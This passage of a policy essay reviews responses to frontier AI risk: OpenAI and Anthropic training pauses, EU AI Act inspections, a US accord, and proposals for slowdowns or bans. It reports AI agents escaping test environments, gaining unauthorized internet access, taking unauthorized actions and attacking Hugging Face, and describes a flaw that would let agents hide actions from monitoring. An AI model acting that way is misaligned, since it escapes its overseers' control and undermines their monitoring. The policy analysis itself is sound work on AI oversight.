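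- **OpenAI, August.** Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. This pause lasted two weeks and is over.
- **OpenAI, September.** OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October.
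- **Anthropic, late summer.** Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported a partial pause on 1 September. It is unclear whether all of this training has resumed.
- **Anthropic, November.** Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. This delay is still running, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

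OpenAI's September pause had a clear trigger and a fairly clear end. The company used the time to attack its own defences, found previously unknown weaknesses and repaired them before it resumed. But the pause lasted eleven days, which is hardly long enough to find out why agents try to escape from a network. Outsiders also couldn't fully check the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

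Anthropic's November delay is harder to assess. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others.

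Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company was also still releasing products that month. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

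Even a real delay may not slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods. The value of the delay therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic does to improve security and alignment before January.

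### Outside checks and legal duties

Governments can make developers submit to outside checks, and the European Union has the strongest such powers among the measures considered here. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Act also requires companies to have outside experts test their most capable models, to monitor models already on the market, and to report serious incidents.

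A fine doesn't help after a takeover, so these powers are useful mainly if officials act early, which requires staff who understand the models. In July, Stan reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). This kind of work can be slow, and METR spent 11 weeks on one question at one company.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escaped agents. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed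 only the requests for information.

It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the law's reach, and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters for takeover because a law that applied only after release would not cover models still in the laboratory.

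The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

1. Controls during training and use that monitor models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking.
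2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Most of it was still a plan in early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then too.

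American companies face some legal pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is investigating several of them. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. The group has 120 days to produce a report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His warning is fair, and it applies to Anthropic's proposals as much as anyone's.

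In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei goes further than the accord and calls for a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess a model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and that regulators could block either step. This would close the gap left by a law that applies only at release. Because the proposed law would cover only leading developers, it would limit the burden on small companies.

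Checks can also become a formality. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's proposals but suspects that an unwilling company could evade any requirement for risk reports, however it was written. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and kept another for its real decisions. He also finds that the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised.

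Even if a takeover was never possible, outside checks can catch models that help criminals, and they discourage companies from making false claims about safety. Their cost depends on the details but is much lower than that of stopping development. They also produce the evidence people need to decide whether more severe measures are justified.

### Slowing down

Amodei called for slower progress in his September essay, using the phrase "pacing the frontier", also the title of a July open letter. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed him what badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable.

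He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or pursue a plan, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one in 2023. The same reasoning, taken further, leads to Bostrom's plan of pausing only once the finished system exists.

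One of his proposals for the law is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout. Lifland calls these numbers very uncertain, and for the longer period he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

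A two-month delay is easy to justify if people use it well. If the risk of takeover is 5% and each year of delay loses 2% of the future's value, then by the break-even formula a two-month delay needs to lower the risk by only about a third of a percentage point. But Amodei hopes for a year or two, and getting that much time would take much stronger measures.

Proposals also differ on how to limit progress. Amodei wants regulators to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the amount of computing that companies use for AI research. A capability threshold interferes only with dangerous models, but someone has to judge how capable and how safe each model is, and experts often disagree about both. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities, but a cap on computing also slows harmless research.

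The main objection to slowing down is that rivals won't. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a slowdown of one or two years would eliminate the American lead unless China slowed down too. He wants to coordinate with China where possible, and to restrict its access to advanced chips so that the lead grows. The White House has taken a small step towards coordination by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

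Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, more time than any country's lead could give it. The pause could end once people had learned to build AI safely. It could also end if the talks failed because China was determined to build superintelligence, in which case he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

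Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make its risks very small. The argument about authoritarian states would be much weaker if they paused too and others could verify it. The argument about benefits would still apply, though like Vermeer's it is weaker against a short pause. Amodei differs most from Lifland in his confidence that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without explaining it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would be judging its own main product.

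### Prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would set the limit earlier. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he identifies three properties that together make an AI system dangerous: autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow. A system that summarises any document may be general and intelligent, but it doesn't act by itself. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties and prevent companies from building systems that have all three.

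Governments would first require companies to account for the computing they use to train and run AI. They would then set hard caps on both, and makers of AI chips would build in security features that help enforce the caps. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so inspectors would not have to watch every programmer. Developers of systems that came close to combining the three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would have legal protection.

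This would give up much less than a ban on all advanced AI. People could still use AI to design materials or to find some of the cures that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring. If a takeover was never possible, we would lose only what autonomous general systems alone could achieve. Nobody knows how much that is, but companies are investing heavily in autonomous agents, which suggests that they expect it to be a lot.

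Enforcement is the hardest part. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a cap that barely prevents a dangerous system today would in five years allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as much computing as that system would then need. After ten years the factor would be about a thousand. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would affect ordinary businesses and universities. They would also have to deal with the chips already in use, which lack the new security features.

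Aguirre compares long-term control of AI to agreements on nuclear weapons. The comparison is partly encouraging, because those agreements have helped keep the number of nuclear states small for decades. But a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and leave physical traces, whereas a finished AI model can be copied in minutes. A programmer can also easily turn a tool, such as a model that answers questions, into an autonomous agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run repeatedly. Judging by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a ban on autonomous general systems might have to cover products that companies already sell, if not now then soon.

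Even an imperfect ban could slow the largest projects, which need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Whether this benefit would outweigh the danger of secret development depends on how many governments join and how well they can inspect each other.

Supporters of a ban also have to explain how it could end. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once humanity had the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to decide. Scientific consensus could take a very long time, given how much LeCun and Hinton disagree about the danger. Researchers would also struggle to show that systems nobody may build are safe, though they could make progress with weaker ones. A government could have the ban lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers would then have to review the evidence, but companies could stockpile chips and wait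 for the ban to lapse.
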